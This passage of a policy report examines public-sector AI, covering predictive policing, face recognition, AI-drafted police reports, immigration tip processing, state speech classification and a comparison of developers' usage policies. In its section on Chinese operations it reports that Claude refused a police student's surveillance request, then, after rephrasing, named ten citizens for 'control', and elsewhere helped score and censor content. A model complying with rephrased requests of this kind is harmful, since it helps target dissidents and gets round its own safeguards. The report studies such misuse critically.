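Calls from residents weaken the feedback loop because they come in whether or not an officer is nearby. The loop is therefore probably worst for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and milder for burglary. If the system gives residents' reports and patrol discoveries equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols in the long run, which is fairly close to the right share. But the formula assumes, incorrectly, that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

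Ensign and colleagues also propose filtering the data that goes into the prediction software, without changing the software itself. If police spend 90% of their time in A, the filter discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose crime rates are equal and officers discover a crime on one visit in ten. In 100 visits, they would discover nine crimes in A and one in B, and the filter would keep an average of 0.9 from each. A supplier could offer this filter today if the customer's records show which crimes officers discovered on patrol. The crime reports that The Markup obtained from Plainfield, New Jersey, did not show this.

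Plainfield provided the clearest public test of whether the predictions came true. A patrol might deter the crime that the software predicted, so The Markup needed predictions that police had not acted on. Plainfield had paid US$20,500 for its first year of Geolitica and then hardly used it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions for the city from 2018, each naming a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet across. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported. The success rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The software predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered.

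A forecast of rare events can be useful even if its success rate is low, since a box with a 1% chance of a robbery may still be the best place to send a patrol. The forecast is better compared with chance, or with what officers already know. The Markup judged the predictions slightly better than throwing darts at a map, and the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that her officers thought they could do about as well from experience. But Plainfield is one small city, and Geolitica had warned Elgin that the software might not work well where there was little crime.

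Geolitica was well placed to notice the problem in Plainfield because it recorded when officers visited its boxes. Its records showed visits to 129 of the 23,760 boxes. Its website still quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol them. The company closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the crime prediction code.

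The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether a particular person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits. It mostly doesn't restrict predictions about where crime will happen.

### Matching faces

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for faces in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1. The police set a threshold, and the software reports any pair that scores above it. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people the police want but also returns more strangers who resemble them. Scores are not comparable between products, so a threshold of 0.64 may be strict in one and lax in another.

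British police use facial recognition in two main ways. In live recognition, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In retrospective recognition, an investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect searches for a match in the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs.

London's live facial recognition system makes few known mistakes. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after alerts, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten alerts were false, roughly one for every 96 arrests, whereas 86% of the people on the list in the welfare example above were honest. Officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged, each for less than five minutes.

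The threshold explains much of the difference. The National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory, tested the Met's software, which is made by the Japanese company NEC. Computer Weekly reported that at a threshold of 0.6, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software would wrongly match one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, scanning three million people would produce 500 false alerts. At 0.64 the laboratory found no false positives, according to ID Tech Wire, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 0.64 as the typical setting. Below 0.6, errors became more common and disproportionately affected Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

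Eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts were Black. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant, but whether it was depends on what proportion of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 such years. If 40% were, it would do so about once in 80.

Police defend live facial recognition by pointing to arrests that officers would otherwise have struggled to make. The Metropolitan Police report more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, including more than 100 of sex offenders, and say more than 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, police mounted cameras on lampposts and switched them on for 24 operations. They made 173 arrests and had one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, according to the Metropolitan Police's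 *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. One person arrested had been at large for more than 20 years.

The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The Met also says that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, but this is much weaker evidence that the cameras reduce crime, because the force gives no figure for a similar area without cameras and the operations brought extra officers to the high street. Results also vary by place. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by rail police in London cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without leading directly to any arrests.

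Critics object to the scanning itself as much as to the errors. The BBC quotes Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch as saying that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists also include people who must obey court conditions. The group supported a legal challenge by Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner whom officers had detained for about 30 minutes after a false match in 2024, but the Met won. The Met says 80% of Londoners support live recognition, while *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns. People may want the police to catch rapists and still worry about errors and privacy. In November 2026, 100 Met officers began trying out handheld face recognition on the street, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

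#### Searches of the police database

Retrospective searches have a worse record. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's software, made by Cognitec, that compared photographs of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, the software also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false positives and found 91.9% of the true matches. At 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

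Police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024. They raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces had complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Nobody has shown how many of the lost matches were correct. The complaint may have had some substance, because the laboratory used good, posed photographs of volunteers, and a strict threshold probably misses more people in grainy security footage. Still, the police judged the tool by how many leads it produced, including false ones. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard of the bias only in late 2025, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing.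 The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias.

Here the customer chose the threshold. A supplier could refuse to let any customer set it below a level at which independent tests had found serious bias. Police would then have to argue openly for an exception.

#### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched a blurry still from a shop camera to his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. Three years later the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. The Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always tell defendants that they used the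 software.

In Britain, Thames Valley Police told a man named Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had themselves compared the pictures before arresting him.

That defence is wrong about how these errors happen. The software searches a huge number of faces for the one most like the suspect's, so its wrong matches tend to be innocent people who look very similar. An officer who compares the two pictures, or a witness who sees the match in a line-up, is then likely to make the same mistake. Independent evidence, such as where the person was at the time, is a far better check. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams bars police from arresting anyone because of a face match alone, or because of a line-up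 that follows directly from one.

#### The limits in EU law

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it, normally in advance. Croydon's watchlists, which led to 37 arrests for breaches of court conditions, would be hard to fit within these exceptions.

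The Act also directly forbids suppliers from building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how the American company Clearview AI built its product.

### Reports drafted by a language model

Axon, an American company that sells Tasers and police body cameras, launched Draft One, software that drafts police reports, in April 2024. After an incident, the software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. A language model from OpenAI, which Axon accesses through Microsoft's cloud, then turns the transcript into a report in the officer's voice, with bracketed gaps where the officer must add details. The officer edits and signs the report.

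The model works from audio, so its draft can include what people said but not what they silently did. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", the transcript includes those words but not the movements of the person on the ground. The draft may therefore favour the officer's account even if the model makes no mistake. Background noise can also cause errors. In Heber City, Utah, software of this kind picked up a Disney film playing in the room and reported that an officer had turned into a frog. Any officer would catch that error, but a misheard name or a denial attributed to the wrong person would be easier to miss.

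The argument for Draft One is that it saves time, since officers spend a large part of their shifts writing. Axon advertised an 82% cut in writing time at one Colorado force. *No Man's Hand* (2024), by Ian Adams and colleagues, tested the claim in a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized American police department. Officers with the AI tool took about as long as those without it. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year gave the same result. The trial tested an early version in one department, and later versions may do better, but it is stronger evidence than a customer's own estimate. With any tool of this kind, an officer who checks a draft carefully loses some of the time the draft saved.

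In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had finished with it. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", to spare police and prosecutors disputes over disclosure. Without the draft, a defence lawyer who finds a false statement in a report cannot tell whether the officer or the model wrote it. Nobody can measure how much officers change the drafts either, which would be the simplest way to find out whether they read them. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI.

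Legislators have since overruled Axon's choice in some places. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written with AI to disclose that fact and name the program used. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on. Utah also requires disclosure and the officer's signed confirmation, but its law is less strict about drafts. Axon could have kept the drafts from the start at little cost, and a developer supplying the model could have made that a condition of sale.

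### Language models in immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, receives many tips from the public. It has processed them with a tool from the data company Palantir since 2025, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026. Language models translate tips that are not in English and briefly summarize each tip, so that staff can find urgent ones faster. ICE also uses Palantir's software to track immigrants, as The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) notes.

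Much of the work of summarising tips is clerical, but a tip may come from an angry neighbour or a former partner, and a summary that keeps the address but omits signs of a grudge could send agents to someone's door. The inventory describes the models only as commercially available, so outsiders cannot tell which developer's usage policy applies. The developer may not know about the use either if Palantir bought access through a cloud company.

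In the other well-documented case, an immigration agent used ChatGPT directly, without an integrator. Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described the incident in a November 2025 ruling on the force that immigration agents had used against protesters and journalists. Body camera footage showed the agent giving ChatGPT a brief description of an encounter and several images, and asking it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that this further undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the footage. Draft One works from a recording, but ChatGPT had so little information that it would have had to invent much of any full narrative. OpenAI could hardly have identified the user as a federal agent from the account alone, but a request to write an official report on the use of force is recognisable from its wording.

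### What happened when suppliers set limits

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted sales of face recognition. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred American police from using its product for a year, and in 2021 extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until Congress passed a law on face recognition, which Congress had still not done five years later.

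These decisions kept the companies' own products out of many police departments, but police continued to buy face recognition from specialist firms. Detroit police arrested Woodruff almost three years after the moratoria began. IBM's restraint was also narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about £54.7 million for a British Home Office biometrics system that was to include face matching. IBM said this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

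In May 2024 Microsoft extended its restriction to language models. It barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition, and police anywhere from using it for live face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras. The change came about a week after Axon launched Draft One on the same service, but it did not affect Draft One, which does not identify faces. A firm limit on one use of a model can therefore leave the same customer free to use the model in other ways that affect people's liberty.

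In 2019, on the advice of its ethics board, Axon decided not to put face matching on its body cameras. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that matched faces against a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Axon described the pilot as early research. The company had made its 2019 promise voluntarily, and no customer or regulator could enforce it.

In October 2025 campaigners noticed that Flock Safety, which sells licence plate cameras to American police, was offering a feature called Distress Detection. It would use the company's gunshot-detecting street microphones to listen for human voices in distress. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the feature could send armed police to any loud argument and would break eavesdropping laws in several states. Flock withdrew it from all customers in July 2026, citing "careful consideration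 and community consultation". The microphones are still on the streets listening for gunshots and fireworks, so the company could probably restore the feature with a software update.

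## When governments use AI to sort and judge speech

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as threats and harmless posts. Building one for speech used to take thousands of hand-labelled examples. A language model can do the job from a paragraph of instructions, and anyone who edits the paragraph changes what the model detects. A city could use the same model to hide insults on its own web page and to list its critics, and the two requests would look much alike to the developer.

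### Moderation and censorship

Moderation means that whoever runs a forum decides what appears there. Censorship means that a state uses its power to stop people from saying something or to punish them for saying it. Writing for Techdirt in July 2026, Mike Masnick argued that only officials, or people working at their behest, can censor, while a company that removes a post is choosing what it wants to be associated with. The US State Department, by contrast, had announced that it would deny visas to foreigners who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking, because it regarded such work as censorship. A federal judge temporarily blocked the policy, ruling that it probably targeted people for protected viewpoints, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

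Masnick's definition works less well where a government runs the forum or pressures the company that does. When a city moderates comments on its own page, a mistake hides one comment, which the commenter can post elsewhere. American courts have generally held that a public body may remove threats or off-topic material from such a page but not opinions it dislikes, so the commenter can sue.

An agency can also flag posts to a platform and ask it to remove them, which can affect anyone who uses the platform. The author loses the post, or some of its readers, and can appeal to the platform, but may never learn that a government was involved, which makes it hard to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, because they had not shown a close enough link between the officials' requests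 and the platforms' decisions. The Justice Department later settled a suit alleging that the State Department under President Biden had funded and promoted private companies' tools for suppressing lawful speech online. A settlement by a rival administration is weak evidence of what happened, but a developer could easily end up in those companies' position.

When a government scores people by what they say, their posts stay online, but they may be questioned, put on a watchlist or stripped of a visa. Nobody has to tell them about the score. A court can overturn a decision based on the score, but by then the person may have spent weeks in detention.

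Finally, a government can order a platform to take speech down, which affects readers as well as the author. Under EU law, an authority can order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour, and both the platform and the author can challenge the order in court. Chinese users have no independent court in which to bring such a challenge. Governments can make similar demands of AI companies. Abdalla records a discussion of the difficulties companies face when governments ask them to restrict what their models generate. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that Chinese developers train their models to censor their own output.

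### How a post reaches an official

An agency first collects posts, which determines whose speech the model will process. If it collects only from protesters' accounts, it will flag only protesters, however neutral the model is. Someone then defines what counts as a match, by writing instructions or labelling examples. The model gives each post a category or a score, and the agency decides which scores deserve attention. Finally, the software sends the results to an official, who can decide about a post from its text alone but will be deciding about a person if the results include a name and a page of quotations.

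Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial surveillance platform whose operators had Claude guess the political leanings of people who posted online and rate its confidence in each guess. These ratings are also model output, so nobody can tell how often the guesses are wrong without checking a sample of them.

Suppose a platform carries 10 million posts a day, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, break a rule. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9,000 posts that break the rule and about 100,000 that do not, so roughly 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts would have about five seconds per flag. Giving each one 30 seconds would take more than 110 reviewers. Even if the developer cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 10,000 posts a day, slightly more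 than half of all its flags.

Errors matter more when an agency judges people rather than individual posts. At the 1% rate, someone with 100 lawful posts would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if errors were random (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63). In practice, a classifier looking for support for terrorism will mostly misflag people who often write about wars, so the same journalists, students and refugees will each collect many false flags. Fewer people will be flagged than if errors were random, but an official who sees ten flags on one account may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

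Error rates also differ between languages and dialects. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. If a group writes a tenth of all lawful posts and a classifier wrongly flags them twice as often as other lawful posts, the group receives 18% of the false flags. In a 2022 review commissioned by Meta, the consultancy BSR found that the company had wrongly enforced its rules against Arabic posts more than against Hebrew ones during the fighting of May 2021, possibly in part because reviewers did not always know the dialect.

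Today's language models probably read dialect better than those systems did, but a developer can test this before a sale by running the model on lawful posts in each language and dialect the agency plans to monitor. It should report the results for each one, because a good average can hide a very bad result for a small language.

### Chinese operations that scored speech and named citizens

A false positive rate is useful only if the category is legitimate. In two Chinese operations that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the harm came from correct matches, because the categories were largely people who criticised the government or complained to it.

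The first operation, which Anthropic calls GTG-14021, consisted of three linked sets of activity in China's local security apparatus. All three served what officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to run a system that monitored public sentiment, queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.

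The second user was a police academy student. Claude refused the student's first request for a weekly stability report, but when the student rephrased it, Claude gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The guidance sorted them into those the police should stop from petitioning the authorities, those they should summon for coercive "talks", and those whose movements and communications they should watch closely.

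In the third case, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. The briefings treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and wrote a manual so that colleagues could repeat the work.

Anthropic has medium confidence that the other operation, GTG-14022, was the work of a contractor with government clients. The contractor told Claude to act as a senior public opinion analyst for the Chinese government. Claude scored foreign news articles and other content by political sensitivity and rewrote them in official vocabulary, so that "Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities" and human rights violations appeared in scare quotes. Some briefings recommended action that only a state could take.

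This system handled only about 15 to 30 articles a day, few enough for one clerk to read. The contractor was buying a finished briefing in the right language every morning, so a developer that looks only for large volumes of posts would miss a customer like this. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making such surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target.

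Anthropic's account is good evidence of what the users asked for and what the model wrote, but much weaker evidence of the consequences, since Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten citizens. The company banned the accounts and acknowledged that its safeguards had worked unevenly, with Claude in one case complying over many sessions without any intervention.

A leaked dataset reported in 2025 showed how a system for sorting speech on a much larger scale might work. It holds 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts for a language model to classify and rank them. Global Voices counted 38 categories, from sports and culture to politics, and concluded that the main purpose seemed to be sorting material related to public opinion. The instructions single out political satire. According to TechCrunch, the model must immediately flag any historical analogy used to comment on current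 political figures, as well as anything about Taiwanese politics.

A language model can recognise an analogy to a long-dead emperor that an older keyword filter would miss. Developers work to improve this ability to read between the lines, but it also makes models better at censorship. The files do not show who built the system or how widely it was used.

Analysts at the security firm SentinelOne studied more than 7,000 lines of leaked work logs and code from TopSec, a private Chinese company, and concluded that it was probably providing content monitoring for state censorship (The Washington Times, 2025).

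### AI checks on visa holders in the United States

In March 2025, State Department officials told Axios about a programme called "Catch and Revoke" (*State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, 2025). It used AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and find people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. One official said that a post that seemed to endorse the October 2023 attack on Israel could be grounds for revoking a visa, and that ignoring public information would be negligent. The government has a legitimate interest here, because states may choose which foreigners to admit, and a 1952 law lets the secretary of state revoke visas.

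The court record covers the officials' actions in more detail than the software. In *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how ICE investigators received about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The investigators wrote reports on fewer than 250 of these people. They would normally have written one on everyone they reviewed, but because there were so many names, they were to focus on people involved in protests.

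The official in charge of the reports was never given a definition of supporting a terrorist organisation. The consular official who recommended action to Secretary of State Marco Rubio had no guidance on what counted as antisemitism, and relied on what he called a common understanding in society. According to the State Department's own website, criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country is not antisemitic. Agents then arrested students and permanent residents, citing protests they had attended, social media posts and opinion articles. Officials acknowledged that none of the reports on them relied on violence or material support for terrorism.

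A language model given the same vague brief would have had to guess at a definition and would have applied that guess to every account. A developer can check for this problem before deployment by asking the agency for its written definition and for examples of lawful posts that nearly meet it. If the agency has neither, nobody can tell whether the classifier works.

University professors' associations challenged the arrests in court in Massachusetts. The government's lawyer told the court that there was "no policy to revoke visas on the basis of protected speech", according to GBH's *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025). But in September 2025, Judge William Young found that officials had targeted people "primarily on account of their First Amendment protected political speech", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s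 Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*.

In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave members of the associations a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court has suspended that part. The appeal is awaiting argument, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a case page from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which brought the suit. In August 2026 the California court held that two provisions of immigration law are unconstitutional when the government uses them against protected speech.

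Neither ruling settles what AI contributed. The Massachusetts plaintiffs alleged that the programme used AI to flag speech critical of Israel (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2025), but the names in the findings came mainly from a website, and human analysts wrote the reports.

In a third case, which addresses the technology more directly, three unions allege that the government uses AI to search for disfavoured opinions among visa holders and permanent residents (UAW, CWA and AFT, *Supplemented Amended Complaint*, 2026). As they describe it, Homeland Security analysts send reports on some of these people to the State Department, whose officials may revoke a visa or declare that a person's presence harms foreign policy. Either step allows immigration agents to arrest the person. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the suit go ahead. He decided only that the unions were entitled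 to sue, and has granted no relief so far, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*.

The unions' members say they have already changed their behaviour. Among those who changed what they did on social media, the subject most often affected was criticism of the Trump administration, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents the unions. One member did not report a wage theft claim for fear of the programme. These answers were gathered for a lawsuit and cannot show how common such fear is. But the fear does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, or even on whether it scans a particular person's posts.

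### When a democracy asks for help with illegal speech

During the riots in England in August 2024, a man used Facebook to urge an attack on a hotel in Leeds that housed asylum seekers. A court jailed him for 20 months. Suppose a democratic government in a similar crisis asks a developer to help it find such posts within minutes. Parliament has defined the offence, courts apply it, and people may be hurt if nobody acts.

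The case for helping is that staff cannot read millions of posts, and a keyword search would also pick up news reports and posts condemning the violence. If the developer refused, the government would still search, probably with a worse tool or a less careful supplier.

One objection to using AI to find incitement is that the offence depends on more than the words. Under American law, speech counts as incitement only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and the words are likely to do so. A classifier can process the words but has little information about the speaker's intent or the crowd that might respond. To find a few criminal posts, the state must also have software read many lawful ones. A system introduced during a riot may stay in use afterwards, and a later minister could turn it on strikes or protests by editing the instructions. A developer that agreed to find any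 illegal speech would also have trouble refusing a government that had outlawed satire.

The two sides could agree on a narrower system. It would search public posts for one offence that is defined in published law and that international human rights law allows a state to prohibit. It would return the matching posts without building a record of their authors. If a person who knows the law and the dialect judged a post criminal, the police could ask the platform for the author's identity through the ordinary legal process.

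In any removal request, the agency would cite the law rather than the platform's own rules, which often forbid more than the law does. The author would receive notice and could appeal. The agency would publish how many flags reviewers rejected, and the system would shut down on a fixed date unless the government justified an extension. The contract would require the agency to tell the developer before changing the category of speech the system flags.

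Investigators who say they need to connect an author's posts to uncover an organised group can do so once they have grounds to suspect that author, with a warrant where the law requires one. A government that insists on a record of every author from the start is asking for a system that scores people by their speech, and a developer has good reason to decline.

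## What developers' usage policies forbid and require of public bodies

A developer that wants to rule out such requests in advance does so mainly through its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may not do with its models and what they must do in sensitive uses. Customers accept these rules when they buy access, and the developer can suspend anyone who breaks them. Because the agreement is between the developer and the customer, a benefit claimant or a suspect normally cannot enforce it, just as the claimants in Michigan could not rely on the MiDAS suppliers' warranties.

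### Seven policies compared

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI and the maker of Grok, introduced its current policy in August. The French developer Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) is a year old, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old. Microsoft sells other companies' models alongside its own, and its code of conduct for business customers dates from April 2025. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to models that customers can download.

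| Developer | Benefits decisions | Police decisions | Surveillance | Censorship for a government | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed with review by a qualified person and notice to the person affected | Banned, including suggestions | Ban on tracking without consent, face recognition and predictive policing | Banned | By contract, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate |
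| OpenAI | Allowed with human review | Only with OpenAI's approval and human review | Ban on unauthorised monitoring and profiling, and on live face recognition in public | Silent | Case by case |
| Google | Harmful automated decisions need human supervision | Silent | Ban on tracking or monitoring without consent | Silent | None specific to governments; a general exception for public benefit |
| Microsoft | Allowed with "appropriate human oversight" | Ban on predicting crime from a profile alone, and on face recognition for US police | Ban on persistent tracking without consent | Silent | Written into some clauses |
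| Meta (Llama 4) | Ban on discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct; silent on human review | Silent | Ban on collecting or inferring private data without a legal right | Silent | Silent in the policy; Meta considers requests |
| SpaceXSI | Ban on high-stakes automated decisions | Silent | Ban on stalking, espionage and breaches of privacy; silent on the state | Silent | Silent |
| Mistral AI | Silent | Silent | Ban on content that invades privacy | Silent | Silent |

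All seven developers forbid illegal use, so customers must obey the law even where a policy has no specific rule. This protects people less when the customer can change the law. Only Anthropic explicitly forbids censorship on behalf of a government. A critic of a censorship system built on another company's model would have to rely on a broader clause, such as OpenAI's ban on uses that interfere with people's exercise of their human rights, or Microsoft's ban on classifying or filtering content in ways that harm people or society. Either clause could cover a system that flags satire, but a government that thinks satire harms society could cite Microsoft's clause to defend the system.

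A company's policies can also differ between its products. In 2026 Meta added bans on social scoring and predictive policing to the policy for its Meta AI assistant, according to Somantix Ledger's *The Rest*. The Llama 4 policy has no such bans.

The developers that ask for human involvement ask for different amounts of it. Google asks for "supervision", which could mean that one official oversees a thousand decisions and opens ten of them. Anthropic wants a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation to review each one before the agency acts on it. SpaceXSI bans automated decisions but does not mention human involvement, so it is unclear whether the ban still applies if a caseworker signs off on the decision. The ban also appears in a list of ways to break the law, so SpaceXSI may have meant it to cover only illegal automated decisions.

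### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic bans some sensitive uses outright and allows others on conditions. A police force may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, detain or prosecute anyone, or decisions about sentencing and parole. Because the ban covers suggestions, an officer who reviews the model's advice and makes the final decision still breaks the policy. Anthropic also bans predictive policing, face recognition and tracking people without their consent, even if the tracking only involves analysing old data. No one may use Claude to find specific content to censor on behalf of a government organisation.

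The second tier covers decisions about who is eligible for public benefits, how much they receive, and whether their benefits are suspended or terminated. It also covers immigration, asylum and citizenship status, and the outcome of administrative cases, which would include unemployment appeals like Nevada's. Claude may recommend an outcome in these cases if a qualified person reviews it and the agency clearly tells the person affected that it used AI. The agency does not have to name Claude or Anthropic, so a claimant who learns that "AI" recommended a refusal may still not know which company to complain to.

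The tiers do not follow the severity of the possible harm. Claude is allowed to recommend that someone be refused asylum but not that police question someone, even though a wrongful refusal may put a person in far more danger than wrongful questioning.

Some government work falls under both tiers. A consular official might ask Claude whether to revoke a student's visa. Claude may recommend an answer, subject to review and disclosure, because the question concerns immigration status. But gathering and analysing months of the student's social media posts to reach that recommendation probably breaches the ban on monitoring online activities without consent. Recommending that agents arrest the student would breach the ban on law enforcement decisions.

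The limits of the censorship ban are also unclear, because Anthropic exempts content moderation that does not serve a banned purpose. A city that hides insults on its own web page is moderating a forum, but it is also a government organisation deciding which speech to remove. The exemption probably covers the city, but it would be less help to police looking for incitement during a riot, since they would use what they found to decide whom to investigate.

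Anthropic has changed these limits over time. Under its *Usage Policy* (2024), police could use Claude only for back-office work, such as summarising documents, and for finding missing persons. The current policy lets police use Claude unless the use is on the banned list or impairs people's rights. In 2025, between the two policies, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the limits on surveillance.

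Anthropic's usage policy has become stricter on public benefits. The 2024 list of high-risk uses did not mention them. After the changes announced in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the high-risk requirements applied only when the model's output went to consumers, which left it unclear whether they covered tools that only caseworkers see. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation about public benefits.

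#### What the requirements leave out

Anthropic does not require an agency to provide review or disclosure when Claude carries out a decision that a person has already made, or applies a fixed rule or formula without judging the individual. If the law ends a child's benefit at 18, for example, nobody gains from having a caseworker check each age calculation. Anthropic also exempts internal drafting, summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation.

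Another exclusion covers decisions wholly in the person's favour, so an agency may let Claude grant or continue a benefit without human review where the law permits. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify. Anthropic notes that legal duties such as disclosure may still apply, but whether its own disclosure rule applies is less clear.

This lets an agency pay people sooner and have its staff focus on the claims it might refuse. But a mistaken grant can hurt the claimant later if the agency demands the money back with a penalty, as Michigan's did. An agency that grants benefits automatically should therefore be slow to treat its own mistakes as the claimant's dishonesty, but the policy doesn't require this.

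### OpenAI's review rule and security principles

OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include essential government services, migration and law enforcement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) applied the rule to high-stakes "decisions". The 2026 version applies it to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or access to essential services. A system that automatically sends a debt notice now falls more clearly within the rule, even if the agency argues that the notice is not yet a decision.

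OpenAI's rule is broader than Anthropic's in that it makes no exception for fixed rules or favourable outcomes. It does not require the agency to tell the person that AI was involved.

OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before using its models for law enforcement, national security or intelligence. A police officer who wants a model to suggest whom to arrest could therefore ask OpenAI for permission, whereas Anthropic's published policy forbids this outright. The rules that apply may also depend on how police buy the model. Axon's Draft One runs on a Microsoft cloud service, and Microsoft's code of conduct for that service has no rule specifically on police reports.

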